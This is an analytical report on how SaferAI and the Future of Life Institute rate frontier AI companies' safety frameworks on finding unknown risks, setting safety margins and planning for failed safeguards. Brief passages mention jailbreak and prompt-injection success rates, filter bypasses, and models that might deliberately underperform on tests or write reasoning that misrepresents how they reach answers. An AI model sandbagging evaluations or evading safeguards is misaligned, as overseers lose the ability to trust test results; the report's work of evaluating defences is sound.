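OpenAI's original framework, the Preparedness Framework (Beta), set up a workstream to spot new kinds of risk as they appeared and add them to the ones OpenAI tracked. OpenAI also wrote that its list of tracked risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". According to Stelling and colleagues, the later version lacks this emphasis on unknown risks, and OpenAI would have scored higher on risk identification if it had kept that emphasis.

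They don't estimate how much higher. If SaferAI had given the workstream 50% as an internal search and found no outside search, OpenAI would have scored 35% on criterion 1.2, more than three times Amazon's score.

SaferAI can usually point to a competitor with a better practice, but the best current score for this search is 10%, so companies have no good example to copy. The old workstream in the Beta framework is useful evidence because it shows that a leading developer was once willing to commit to the search publicly. That makes it harder for companies to argue that such a commitment is unreasonable.

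OpenAI still has a way to add new risks. The second version of its framework divides risks into Tracked Categories, which currently cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and Research Categories, which include long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI decides which group a risk belongs in based on its own research and, where appropriate, advice from academics, other experts, industry bodies and the US government.

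However, this process mainly helps OpenAI assess a risk once someone has raised it. The old workstream made it somebody's job to find new risks, but the framework no longer commits OpenAI to having people do this.

OpenAI may still do this work without promising it in its framework.

### Looking for new risks after release

Even a careful search before release will miss some risks, because people find uses for a model that its developer never thought of and connect it to other software, which can give it new abilities. SaferAI's criterion 3.2.4 therefore covers new risks that appear after release. Half of the score is for a structured process to find them, with reasons to think it will work, and half is for using the findings, so that a new risk leads to new risk modelling.

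Meta is the only company that did well on both. It describes periodic threat-modelling exercises and workshops with experts, which could add "entirely new risk domains" to its assessments. Meta commits to designing new tests for any new threat the experts identify.

Stelling and colleagues give Meta two different scores for looking for new risks, 50% in their discussion and 75% in their table. Both the discussion and the table give it 75% for acting on those risks. The table also gives Meta 75% for the whole criterion, whereas averaging 50% and 75% would give about 63%, so SaferAI evidently used the higher figure in its totals. The 50% seems easier to justify, because Meta says that the format of the exercises "may vary", gives no schedule for them and doesn't explain why it designed them as it did.

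Meta's process is also hard to trigger. According to Stelling and colleagues, it starts only when a model "can enable the end-to-end execution of a threat scenario", so it could miss models that are dangerous but less capable. One of Meta's published scenarios is a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network. If a model could carry out every stage except the last, and a moderately skilled criminal could finish the job, the model would not trigger the process, even though it had made the attack much easier.

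The trigger could also miss unknown risks. If Meta looks for new scenarios only after a model can carry out one already on its list, a model with a completely unexpected ability might not prompt a search, because it could be harmless in every listed scenario.

The other companies scored much lower. Cohere got 50% on looking for new risks but 0% on acting on them, so its framework gives little reason to think a discovery would change anything. Google DeepMind got 10% on looking and 25% on acting. xAI says it observes how people use its models, but apparently only for "risks such as the kind contemplated herein", meaning the kinds it already lists. Stelling and colleagues give xAI 10% for this in their discussion and 25% in their table.

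SaferAI's governance scores also credit NVIDIA and xAI for other practices that could uncover new risks. NVIDIA interviews its engineering teams to learn about "early warning signs of risks", which helped it get 75% for risk culture. xAI, which got 50%, says that it may survey employees about important future developments in AI. Asking engineers is sensible because they often see a model's odd behavior first, but these practices aren't a dedicated search for unlisted risks before each release. Someone reading only criterion 1.2 would miss them, and the risk culture scores alone might suggest that the companies search more systematically than they do.

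### Which risks companies leave out, and why

If a company leaves a risk off its list without giving a reason, outsiders can't tell whether it considered the risk and rejected it or never thought of it. SaferAI's criterion 1.1.2 covers companies' explanations for leaving risks out.

A company can do well on this criterion by covering all the main risks in the research literature, which for chatbots are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and loss of control, including automated AI research. This also requires breaking loss of control down into more specific dangers, such as deception or a model copying itself. Alternatively, the company can justify what it leaves out by citing scientific research, publishing its own threat modelling or naming the outside experts who agreed. SaferAI gives extra credit to a company that says which risks it might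 add later and what would make it do so.

Only three companies scored above 10%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 50%. It tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Net new means the model makes the harm possible or more likely than it would be with existing tools. OpenAI's Research Categories also show which risks it might track in future, but it doesn't explain which criteria each excluded risk fails.

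Requiring that a risk be measurable is reasonable for a company that plans to set thresholds, since it can't set a threshold for something it can't measure. But people usually notice a new danger before anyone has built a test for it, so the requirement delays tracking when the company knows least about the danger.

Anthropic and G42 each scored 25%. According to a December 2025 sheet from the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic said it had consulted experts about highly persuasive models and concluded that this ability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. G42 named the outside organisations that helped it choose its risk areas. Meta scored only 10%, although its tests for including a risk are similar to OpenAI's.

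Cohere gave the clearest reason of any company and also got 10%. It excludes nuclear and radiological risks, and models that act or replicate on their own, because it considers research on their likelihood immature and often lacking clear theoretical threat models. Cohere is right that some of this research is speculative, and a small company can't study everything. But it treats weak evidence as a reason to stop looking. Evidence for a risk nobody has listed is always weak at first, so a company that applied this standard consistently would never add one until somebody else had done the research. Stelling and colleagues also criticize Cohere for not saying what would change its mind.

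Google DeepMind's 10% is harder to understand. Stelling and colleagues say it is the only company that covers all four of the risk areas they suggest, and they praise it for breaking down loss of control further by considering instrumental reasoning. On a plain reading of the checklist, a company that does both has little left to justify. SaferAI may have wanted a more detailed breakdown, or it may have marked Google DeepMind down for not explaining how it chose its areas. The score isn't good evidence that Google DeepMind leaves out more than its rivals.

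### What FLI's reviewers see

FLI's evidence sheet on risk identification has a row called "Identification of Unknown Risks", but the row has no score of its own. The table gives the main points from the December 2025 edition, alongside SaferAI's scores. The scores for the period after release are averages of the two halves of criterion 3.2.4.

| Company | What FLI recorded under unknown risks | SaferAI: before release | SaferAI: after release |
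|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No measures in the framework to find new areas of risk before release, but adversarial testing, red teaming and bug bounties that could help | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI | Adversarial testing, red teaming and bug bounties to find unknown vulnerabilities and emerging threats | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | A promise to keep assessing whether other areas pose severe risks; early warning tests | 0% | 18% |
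| Meta | Workshops with experts to identify new outcomes and scenarios, followed by new tests | 0% | 75% |
| xAI | No dedicated process, but more realistic test environments | 0% | 13% |

For Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, FLI recorded only that it had found no public safety framework.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts a wider range of practices than SaferAI does, and some of them have little to do with unknown risks. OpenAI's bug bounties, for example, pay outsiders to report security flaws. Finding an unknown vulnerability in OpenAI's network is different from discovering that a model can cause a kind of harm nobody had considered. Google DeepMind's early warning tests are meant to show that a model is approaching a capability threshold in its framework. They look mainly for listed dangers, although Google DeepMind also uses them to detect new ones, according to FLI's sheet.

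Google DeepMind makes a more relevant promise, to keep checking whether severe risks could come from areas its framework doesn't cover, and SaferAI may have been too harsh about it. SaferAI gave Amazon and G42 10% for merely signalling that red teaming could reveal new risks, which doesn't seem like a stronger commitment. A possible explanation is that Google DeepMind is promising to review its framework, not to search each model before release. But even with 10% for internal search, Google DeepMind would have scored only 7% on the criterion.

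SaferAI also gave Meta's workshops no credit under criterion 1.2, because it counted them as monitoring after release. The workshops could just as easily happen before a launch, so Meta's 0% probably understates its interest in unknown risks. FLI's sheet lists the workshops in the unknown-risk row, where a reviewer would see them immediately.

#### The July 2026 Index

In its summary of the July 2026 results, the Future of Life Institute praised Meta for describing its risk identification and threat modelling in more detail, and Google DeepMind for adding manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company to its framework. Meta got a C- for Safety Frameworks and Google DeepMind got a C, but those grades cover much more than the search for unknown risks.

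FLI's summary also gives key recommendations to each of the nine companies, but none is to start an open-ended search. The closest is that xAI should test for a broader range of dangerous abilities. FLI says xAI's evaluations have "gaping holes", but its example is the lack of data on AI research and development, which several other companies already track. Similarly, OpenAI overtook Anthropic in the Risk Assessment domain partly because it ran a broader set of evaluations.

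Breadth is worth rewarding, since a company that tests for six dangers will probably catch more problems than a company that tests for three, and may also find some it wasn't looking for. But a company can add known dangers to its list for years without ever asking its testers to look for dangers that aren't on it.

FLI's reviewers can still respond to new harms. The July 2026 Index added indicators on major safety incidents and on military uses of AI, which its reviewers called an emerging risk. FLI also describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. Safety frameworks mostly concern much larger disasters, but these cases suggest that serious harm can come from outside the few areas companies track.

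SaferAI's fixed list of criteria leaves it less room to account for risks nobody has listed. Criteria 1.2 and 3.2.4 partly make up for that, because they reward companies for finding new risks, even ones SaferAI doesn't know about.

### Can a company promise to find something it can't name?

Companies could object that criterion 1.2 is impossible to meet, because nobody can write a test with a question and a passing score for a danger they haven't thought of. Any promise to look for unknown dangers would then be too vague to mean much, or would become another list of known dangers.

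SaferAI's checklist avoids much of this difficulty because it covers the effort that goes into the search. A company can commit six people to a four-week search, for example, without knowing what they will find.

A drawback of this approach is that companies can promise effort more easily than results. A company could assign six people with the same background who look in the same places and find nothing, and still score well. SaferAI's expertise requirements help, but only to the extent that the company chooses its team well and describes it honestly.

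#### Are the methods good enough?

A more serious objection is that the methods aren't mature enough for companies to commit to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support, describing frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems. What these systems can do depends on how people prompt them, which tools they can use and what other software they interact with. Testers can't try every combination before release, so it's hard to search a system thoroughly.

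But Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems they identify by cause. They attribute some to a lack of scientific consensus and others to a poor fit between AI and traditional risk management. In a third group, experts broadly agree on what to do but organisations fail to do it. This group includes getting developers to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. They also say that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. This suggests that companies could do much better with the methods they have.

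That evidence has limits. A careful person could predict a foreseeable misuse, so it is easier to find than a truly unknown risk. The paper isn't fully independent of the ratings. Two of its co-authors, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, also worked on SaferAI's paper, and another, Robert Trager, is one of FLI's reviewers.

Stelling and colleagues point to several methods that already exist:

- **Reviewing the literature** is the simplest. Staff regularly read new research and incident reports and ask whether their own models could cause similar harm. This finds risks that are new to the company but not to everyone.
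- **Open-ended red teaming** can find completely new risks, but the results depend on who takes part. A team without a chemist will probably miss a new danger in chemistry. Anthropic's 2022 work is one published example.
- **Techniques from other industries** can make the search more systematic. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed several of these for AI companies in 2023. SaferAI's checklist for risk modelling mentions fault trees, in which analysts start with a bad outcome and work backward through everything that could cause it. Because analysts need a bad outcome to start from, fault trees are better at finding new routes to a known harm than new kinds of harm.
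- **Structured exploration of a particular model** goes further than general research. The risk management framework on which SaferAI bases its criteria cites the model card for OpenAI's GPT-4o as a foundation for this.

None of these methods can prove that a model has no unknown risks. A company could combine several, since their weaknesses differ, and publish how it did so without revealing dangerous findings.

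Some people argue that a rigid commitment can distort how companies assess risks. This is a good argument against fixing thresholds too early, because a company may later learn it chose the wrong ones. It is a weaker argument against committing to a minimum amount of open-ended searching, because searchers can still follow whatever they find. A company that discovers a better method can update its framework and explain the change.

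European rules already include a version of this commitment. According to the extracts in the Future of Life Institute's sheet, the EU's Code of Practice calls for model evaluations to include open-ended testing to identify "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Companies that sign and follow the Code will therefore have to do some of this work anyway. The extracts don't specify how long the testing should last or who should do it, so a company could comply with brief testing. SaferAI's checklist would require the company to state how much testing it planned and why that was enough.

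## Do the ratings reward safety margins?

A safety margin allows for the possibility that tests understate what a model can do, and that the model may improve before the next test. Either problem can make a company act too late, even if it is looking for the right dangers.

Suppose a developer has a test of 100 hacking tasks and believes a model becomes dangerous once it can do 60. The test understates the model's ability by 10 tasks, because determined attackers would get more out of the model than the developer's testers do. The model can also do four more tasks each month as people find better ways to use it. The developer tests every three months and has no safety margin, so it plans to strengthen its safeguards when the measured score reaches 60.

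On January 1 the model scores 45, but its real ability is 55. In early February its real ability passes 60, the danger threshold. In April it scores 57, which the developer takes to be safe, although attackers could get it to do 67 tasks. The developer acts in July, when the model scores 69, almost five months after its real ability passed the threshold.

The developer could have avoided this by subtracting both errors from its threshold:

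60 − 10 − (3 × 4) = 38

With a trigger of 38, it would have acted in January. A model that scored 37 in January, just under the trigger, would have a real ability of 47, which would rise to 59 by April, when the next test would catch it. If the new safeguards took a month to install, the trigger would have to drop another four points, to 34.

Better testing reduces the margin the developer needs but doesn't remove it:

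| How often the developer tests | How much the test understates ability | Score at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months | 10 | 38 |
| Every three months | 5 | 43 |
| Every month | 10 | 46 |
| Every month | 5 | 51 |

In practice nobody knows exactly how much a test understates a model's ability, so a developer has to estimate it and choose a cautious figure. The drawback of caution is that strong safeguards can also block legitimate users. With a trigger of 38, those safeguards would apply to a model whose real ability was only 48.

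### The rubric that names margins

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* lists safety margins as one of four indicators of robustness, its criterion for how well a framework allows for uncertainty. The others are redundancies (several methods that back each other up), stress testing of the framework, and regular revisions. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung reason that some threat models will be wrong, some tests will miss dangerous abilities, and some safeguards will work less well than expected.

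Alaga and colleagues give two examples of a margin. A company can put safeguards in place before it needs them, or use stronger safeguards than it needs. In the hacking example, the developer could install safeguards when the model scores 38, or wait until it scores 60 and then install safeguards strong enough for a model that can do 80 tasks. The second approach is weaker if the test understates ability, because the model goes without those safeguards until its measured score reaches 60.

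To get an A, a framework has to satisfy a criterion so fully that any improvement would be marginal, and show effort that clearly matches the stakes. For safety margins, that would probably mean setting numerical triggers well below the point of danger and explaining the gap using measured test error. An F means the framework completely fails the criterion and almost every part needs improvement. A company would probably get an F if it waited until a single test showed that a model was already dangerous, relied on one safeguard, and had no plan to review this approach.

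Graders give one letter for robustness as a whole, so a framework with no margins could still get a B or a C if it did well on the other three indicators. Alaga and colleagues say graders could score all 21 indicators separately, but this would often take too long. They don't define an "adequate" margin, and they acknowledge that their criteria are hard to measure objectively and include no sample commitments. They do ask graders to consider whether the extra robustness is worth its cost.

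The paper grades only five invented frameworks, which get between a C and an E for robustness. It suggests grading real ones through surveys of independent experts, Delphi studies (in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and then grade again), or audits. Audits would be best for grading safety margins, since auditors could see confidential test results and estimate how far the tests understate a model's ability. In March 2026, Stelling and colleagues still described the rubric as proposed but not applied, and none of the earlier assessments they list uses it.

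### What SaferAI scores instead

Stelling and colleagues write that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. But none of their 65 criteria mentions margins in its title, so SaferAI's table of scores has no row for margins.

They do mention safety margins when discussing safeguards against loss of control, saying it is unclear whether companies must have these safeguards working before a model comes within some margin of a critical ability. The highest score for companies' plans to develop such safeguards was 25%.

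SaferAI does score several practices that affect how large a margin a company needs. Criterion 3.2.1 covers how a company monitors its models' abilities. The table shows the three parts most relevant to margins and the score for the whole criterion, which also includes two parts on outside checks.

| Company | Elicitation (30%) | Frequency of testing (25%) | Gains after training (15%) | Whole criterion |
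|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% | 64% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% | 36% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% | 24% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% | 23% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% | 16% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

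**Elicitation** determines how far a test understates a model's ability. SaferAI wants a company to show that its testers try as hard as the people who might misuse the model. OpenAI got 90% for describing several methods in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft recognized the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no figures. Even excellent testers can't use methods that nobody has invented yet, so a company with a high elicitation score still needs a safety margin.

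The frequency of testing determines how much a model can improve between tests. Anthropic got full marks for committing to test both at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power. Naver, a South Korean technology company, got 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

Naver scored 90% for frequency, but there is a problem with using frequency as a substitute for a margin. A testing schedule is useful only if the company acts early enough to allow for what could happen between tests, and a sixfold increase could take a model far past a threshold. Naver also scored 0% for elicitation, so it could test on schedule and get the same falsely reassuring result each time. OpenAI has the best score for elicitation but 0% for frequency.

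**Gains after training** come from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and from tools and other software that people connect to a model. Anthropic accounts for widely available improvements of this kind when it assesses a model. Microsoft promises to retest at least every six months to see how far these improvements have progressed. Seven companies scored 10% or less.

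The two parts on outside checks could help a company estimate its margin. If an independent laboratory repeated the company's test and got a score 10 points higher, the company would have evidence of how much its own test understated the model's ability. Anthropic scored 50% for this kind of replication, and no other company scored above 25%.

A margin can also shrink while the model stays the same, because attackers become more skilled or elicitation takes fewer resources. SaferAI rates how well companies monitor such changes under a separate criterion. Google DeepMind scored 50%, Meta 25%, and the other ten companies 10% or less.

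#### Showing that the thresholds are safe enough

SaferAI comes closest to scoring margins in criterion 2.2.3. To do well, a company must use risk modelling to show that its pairs of capability and safeguard thresholds keep the remaining risk below the level it is willing to accept. Doing this convincingly would be hard without allowing for test error, so a strong answer would probably include a margin.

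Nobody has given a safety margin. In their discussion, Stelling and colleagues give Google DeepMind the highest score, 50%, because the company explains why particular levels of security fit particular threats. For example, it argues that someone who stole a model capable of speeding up AI research could use it to build more powerful models. OpenAI and Meta got 25%, and Stelling and colleagues say that the other nine scored 10% or less.

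Their full table seems to give Google DeepMind only 25% on this criterion. The criterion makes up 13% of the score for risk analysis and evaluation, so the difference would be worth about three points. That would explain why Google DeepMind has 21% for this dimension in the main results and 18% in the full table.

Even 50% may be generous for safety margins, because explaining why a dangerous model needs strong security doesn't show that the company will notice the danger in time.

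To judge whether a company's safety margin is wide enough, we also need to know how much risk the company will accept. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a limit of less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. With a limit like that, a company could work out how often its test might miss a dangerous model and set its trigger accordingly. None of the twelve companies states its limit as a combination of probability and severity.

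Some companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous ability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI has a similar clause. Stelling and colleagues also report an industry argument that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That concern is real, but if a safety margin shrinks when a competitor becomes careless, it no longer measures how close a company is to causing harm.

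#### How much a margin is worth

Criterion 2.2.3 makes up 3.25% of SaferAI's overall score. Elicitation adds 1.5%, frequency of testing 1.25% and gains after training 0.75%, so the four together make up 6.75%.

Suppose two companies have identical frameworks, except that one strengthens its safeguards at a score of 38 and the other waits until 60. They would score the same on elicitation, frequency and gains after training. If the first company explained its choice, SaferAI might give it more credit under criterion 2.2.3. An increase from 10% to 50% on that criterion would raise its overall score by 1.3 percentage points.

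### What FLI's reviewers found in 2026

None of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s 37 indicators is named after safety margins. A reviewer could give credit for margins under Risk Analysis and Evaluation, but FLI's summary of the reviewers' findings on safety frameworks doesn't mention them.

Two indicators in the Risk Assessment domain cover the errors that make margins necessary. One measures how openly a company describes its elicitation. In July 2026, FLI reported that the leading companies documented testing "helpful-only" versions of their models, which they had not trained to refuse dangerous requests, and using scaffolding, software that helps a model plan and use tools. FLI praised Anthropic for strong elicitation, while its reviewers found xAI's weak.

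Neither this indicator nor SaferAI's elicitation score requires a company to estimate how much of a model's ability its testers failed to bring out, an estimate it would need to set a safety margin.

The other indicator covers human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether AI makes people better at causing harm. For example, researchers might give 20 volunteers a model and another 20 only a search engine, then ask all of them to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that requires skills similar to those for making a weapon. If 12 people with the model succeeded and only four without it did, the model probably helped.

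FLI found that no company had run a trial like this on the flagship model it was graded on. One reviewer called this "a big threat vector". Many thresholds are about what people could do with a model's help, and a written test score is only indirect evidence of that. Without trials, a company may not know whether danger begins at a test score of 60 or 40, so it could set a 20-point margin below the wrong number.

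Companies might reply that these trials are slow and that a newer model could replace the tested one before a trial ends. Small trials can also give misleading results. If eight people had succeeded with the model and five without it, chance could easily explain the difference. These are good reasons to combine trials with faster tests and to keep a wider safety margin while waiting for the results.

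#### Thresholds without numbers

FLI's reviewers also complained that companies' thresholds are "rarely quantitative", a weakness that FLI says has persisted since earlier editions. FLI recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable.

SaferAI found much the same. On quantitative capability thresholds, eight of the twelve companies it rated scored 10% or less, and none scored above 25%. No company scored above 10% on numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often people bypass them.

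If a company's threshold is "meaningful uplift", it is hard to say what would count as a safe distance below it. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is more useful. Part of it is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace is sustained for several months. OpenAI could build in a margin by acting when a generation takes half the 2024 time.

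Google DeepMind has moved in the other direction. According to Stelling and colleagues, its earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI substantially speeding up AI research. The next version referred only to "historical rates".

Companies can also get a rough margin by using several levels. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have thresholds that trigger different responses as a model's abilities grow, and SaferAI gave each company 50% for qualitative thresholds. Google DeepMind, which mostly uses a single level, got 25%. A lower level gives a company time to prepare for the next one, but it protects people only if the company sets it low enough. Google DeepMind's early warning tests could serve the same purpose if the company commits to act on the warnings.

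A company that chooses a precise score on a bad test may feel safer than it should. FLI reports that AI systems score close to the maximum on some of the benchmarks for their most dangerous abilities. A model that scores 99 out of 100 could be slightly better than the test requires or far better, and the company can't tell which.

### What a written margin looks like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written from the perspective of a hypothetical AI developer, mentions safety margins several times. METR based it mainly on the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice and says that it doesn't represent METR's view of an ideal framework. Nobody has checked it for legal compliance with the Code. METR released it into the public domain, with placeholders where companies can add their own tests and safeguards.

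The imaginary developer promises to use the best available elicitation and to include margins for uncertainty in its measurements. It will also apply margins, based on how uncertain it is, when deciding whether to develop or release a model. To determine which risks are unacceptable, it will use margins along with test results, threat modelling, and the likely scale and probability of harm.

These commitments are better than most because they make margins part of the decision and connect their size to uncertainty. But they don't specify how large a margin should be. A company could copy them, choose a margin of one point and claim to have kept its promise.

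METR also builds in a margin through timing. Before the developer builds a model that could carry out cyberattacks on the scale of a national government's, the developer's security must meet a standard from the research organization RAND for protecting models from theft. Alaga and colleagues recommend putting safeguards in place before they are needed, as this requirement does. The requirement depends on the developer predicting what a model will be able to do before building it.

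The sample also includes a note that scores on its cyber benchmarks do not map clearly to a model's capacity for real-world harm. This is a reason for a company to explain how it chose its safety margin and to change the margin as the evidence improves.

The developer in the hacking example could write something more specific:

> We believe a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 60 of our 100 tasks. We will apply our stronger safeguards when a model scores 38. We subtract 10 points because outside testers have obtained scores up to 10 points higher than ours, and 12 because models have improved by up to four points a month and we test every three months. We will publish any change to these figures and our reasons for it.

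Outsiders could check whether the company kept this promise and dispute each number. The promise would probably score well on SaferAI's criterion for quantitative thresholds and help with criterion 2.2.3, though the company would still have to show that its safeguards were strong enough.

### Would SaferAI's high scorers do well on a broader rubric?

Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics, such as the one by Alaga and colleagues. They argue that words like "robustness" describe a good quality but not the practices that would achieve it, and that their criteria add that detail.

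This is plausible at the top of SaferAI's scale, because a company that scored 90% on everything would have to show that its thresholds kept risk within its limits. But the highest overall score is 34%, and a company at that level could raise its score a lot by adding audits, committees and more frequent testing without adopting a safety margin. Even a company with 0% on criterion 2.2.3 would score about 97% overall if it had 100% on every other criterion.

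SaferAI's ratings can also fail to reward redundancy. In some areas, including security measures, SaferAI counts only the higher of two scores, so a company with 90% for its own measures gets 90% whether or not an outsider verifies them. Graders using the rubric would have reason to prefer the company with outside verification, since it might catch something the company had missed.

The two systems also differ on more than robustness. Alaga and colleagues want graders to consider whether a company has the staff, money and skills to keep its promises. The careless version of Corvane, which has a detailed framework but a red team with no staff, got 75% in the SaferAI example but would do badly on this criterion. Alaga and colleagues also want companies to describe their commitments as briefly as possible, while SaferAI gives more credit for detail.

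Graders could test the claim by applying the rubric to the twelve frameworks that SaferAI has scored. For now, FLI's grades offer only weak support. Anthropic and OpenAI rank first and second in both SaferAI's ratings and FLI's Safety Frameworks domain, but FLI borrowed that domain's structure from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence.

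## How do the ratings score plans for when safeguards fail?

Even a company that strengthens its safeguards early may find that they don't work. Suppose a developer concludes that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, so it releases the model with a filter that blocks questions about such work. A few weeks later, someone posts a way around the filter on a public forum. The outcome then depends on how good the developer's evidence was that the filter would work, how soon it notices the problem, who has to act, and whether it will withdraw the model if it can't fix the filter.

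SaferAI scores each of these steps, but the criteria fall under three dimensions and no subtotal combines them. The table collects these scores from the full table in the March 2026 paper.

| Company | Evidence that security will work (3.1.1.2) | Evidence that misuse safeguards will work (3.1.2.2) | Monitoring of safeguards (3.2.2) | Escalation (4.1.4) | Putting development on hold (2.2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
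| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 43% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 25% | 43% | 50% | 25% |
| G42 | 10% | 0% | 21% | 75% | 25% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 25% | 23% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 25% | 4% | 0% | 25% |
| Amazon | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% | 10% | 75% | 25% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
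| Naver | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| **Weight in overall score** | 1.75% | 1.75% | 5% | 1.6% | 3.25% |

These criteria make up about 13% of a company's overall score. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got at least 25% on all of them. Amazon scored highest for showing that its security will work, but got 0% for checking later whether its safeguards still work.

### Evidence before the threshold

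SaferAI scores evidence for security, which protects a model from theft, separately from evidence for safeguards against misuse. For both, it wants the company to show, before any model reaches the capability threshold, that its planned measures will be enough. For example, a company might aim to resist 99.9% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It could publish experiments showing how much refusal training a model needs to reach that figure. On security, a company that only has a process for collecting evidence can't score above 50%.

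Amazon got 50% on security, the highest score. It checks some of its most important security components with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software does what its designers intended. No other company offers evidence this strong, but proving that encryption works doesn't stop an employee with legitimate access from stealing a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got 25% because they test their security but don't show in advance that it will meet their thresholds.

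Six companies share the top score for misuse safeguards, which is only 25%. Amazon and Microsoft promise to test each model again with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI lists "potential safeguard efficacy assessments" without committing to any of them. Anthropic and Meta commit to stress-testing, but Meta does so only for "models that are not being considered for external release", which leaves out the models the public could attack.

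Companies also tend to describe their safeguards in less detail for more dangerous models. Anthropic's version 2.2 listed detailed safeguards for ASL-2, the lower of the two AI Safety Levels it covered in depth, but gave mostly general aims for ASL-3, such as "defense in depth". OpenAI describes its security for models with High capability but not for the more dangerous Critical level, and G42 defines its misuse safeguards for three of its four levels. This may simply be because companies already use the lower-level safeguards and know what they involve. But a company that waits for a dangerous model before designing its safeguards will have to design them while its staff are eager to release the model.

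#### Models that act against their developers

In SaferAI's ratings of risk treatment, companies score lowest on safeguards against loss of control, with a median of 6%. SaferAI calls these safeguards assurance processes, meaning ways to show that a model won't cause harm on its own even if it has dangerous abilities. Companies get credit for saying when they will need these processes, setting technical milestones for developing them, and explaining why they expect to finish in time.

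SaferAI also wants companies to state and test their assumptions. A company might assume, for example, that its model isn't deliberately doing badly on tests, or that the reasoning the model writes out reflects how it reaches its answers. If either assumption is wrong, the safeguards could pass every test and still be failing. Google DeepMind got the top score on this, 50%, because it recognizes that its approach depends on assumptions, although it doesn't list them for specific safeguards.

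OpenAI scores highest for assurance processes overall, at 30%. It describes how a safe model should behave; for example, the model should be unable to carry out tasks autonomously. Anthropic promises to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but, according to Stelling and colleagues, gives no road map for doing so.

### Why no company sets a measurable safeguard threshold

A company can't tell that a safeguard has failed unless it knows how well the safeguard was supposed to work. SaferAI gives credit for setting numerical thresholds for safeguards on released models, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% or a refusal rate above 99%. OpenAI and Anthropic got 10% on this criterion and the other ten companies got 0%, because none of them gives a figure like this.

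The developers do describe their aims in words. On the matching qualitative criterion, OpenAI got 75% for setting separate aims for resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use and restricting access to vetted users. Anthropic got 50% for its ASL-3 aim of making it highly unlikely that realistic attackers could "consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Meta got 10% for promising to reduce risk to "moderate levels", which it doesn't define.

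Companies score higher on security, where they can use an existing scale. Google DeepMind scored 50% for numerical security thresholds because it uses RAND's security levels. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can draw on established cybersecurity practice, but that misuse safeguards have no equivalent. The peer ceiling is 74% for security measures and 40% for misuse safeguards.

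A jailbreak success rate also depends on how many attempts it counts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and attempts are independent, someone who tries 15 times has a 14% chance of getting through, and someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance. A company could therefore advertise a 1% jailbreak success rate for a filter that a patient attacker would usually beat.

Numeric thresholds can still be useful because they can include the number of attempts. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker counts attempts when it measures prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material a model processes. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A company could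 promise, for example, that no more than 2% of skilled testers will get past its filter within 50 attempts. It might pick the wrong figures at first, but outsiders could repeat the test and argue for better ones.

Companies may also avoid numbers because it is much easier to prove that they missed a 2% target than that they failed to make something "highly unlikely", and violations can now bring fines in California.

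### Noticing that a safeguard has weakened

A filter that works at release may fail six months later because attackers learn from one another. SaferAI's criterion 3.2.2 covers how companies check for this. The company's own monitoring counts for 40% of the score, outside review of its monitoring methods for 30%, and outside replication of its tests for 30%.

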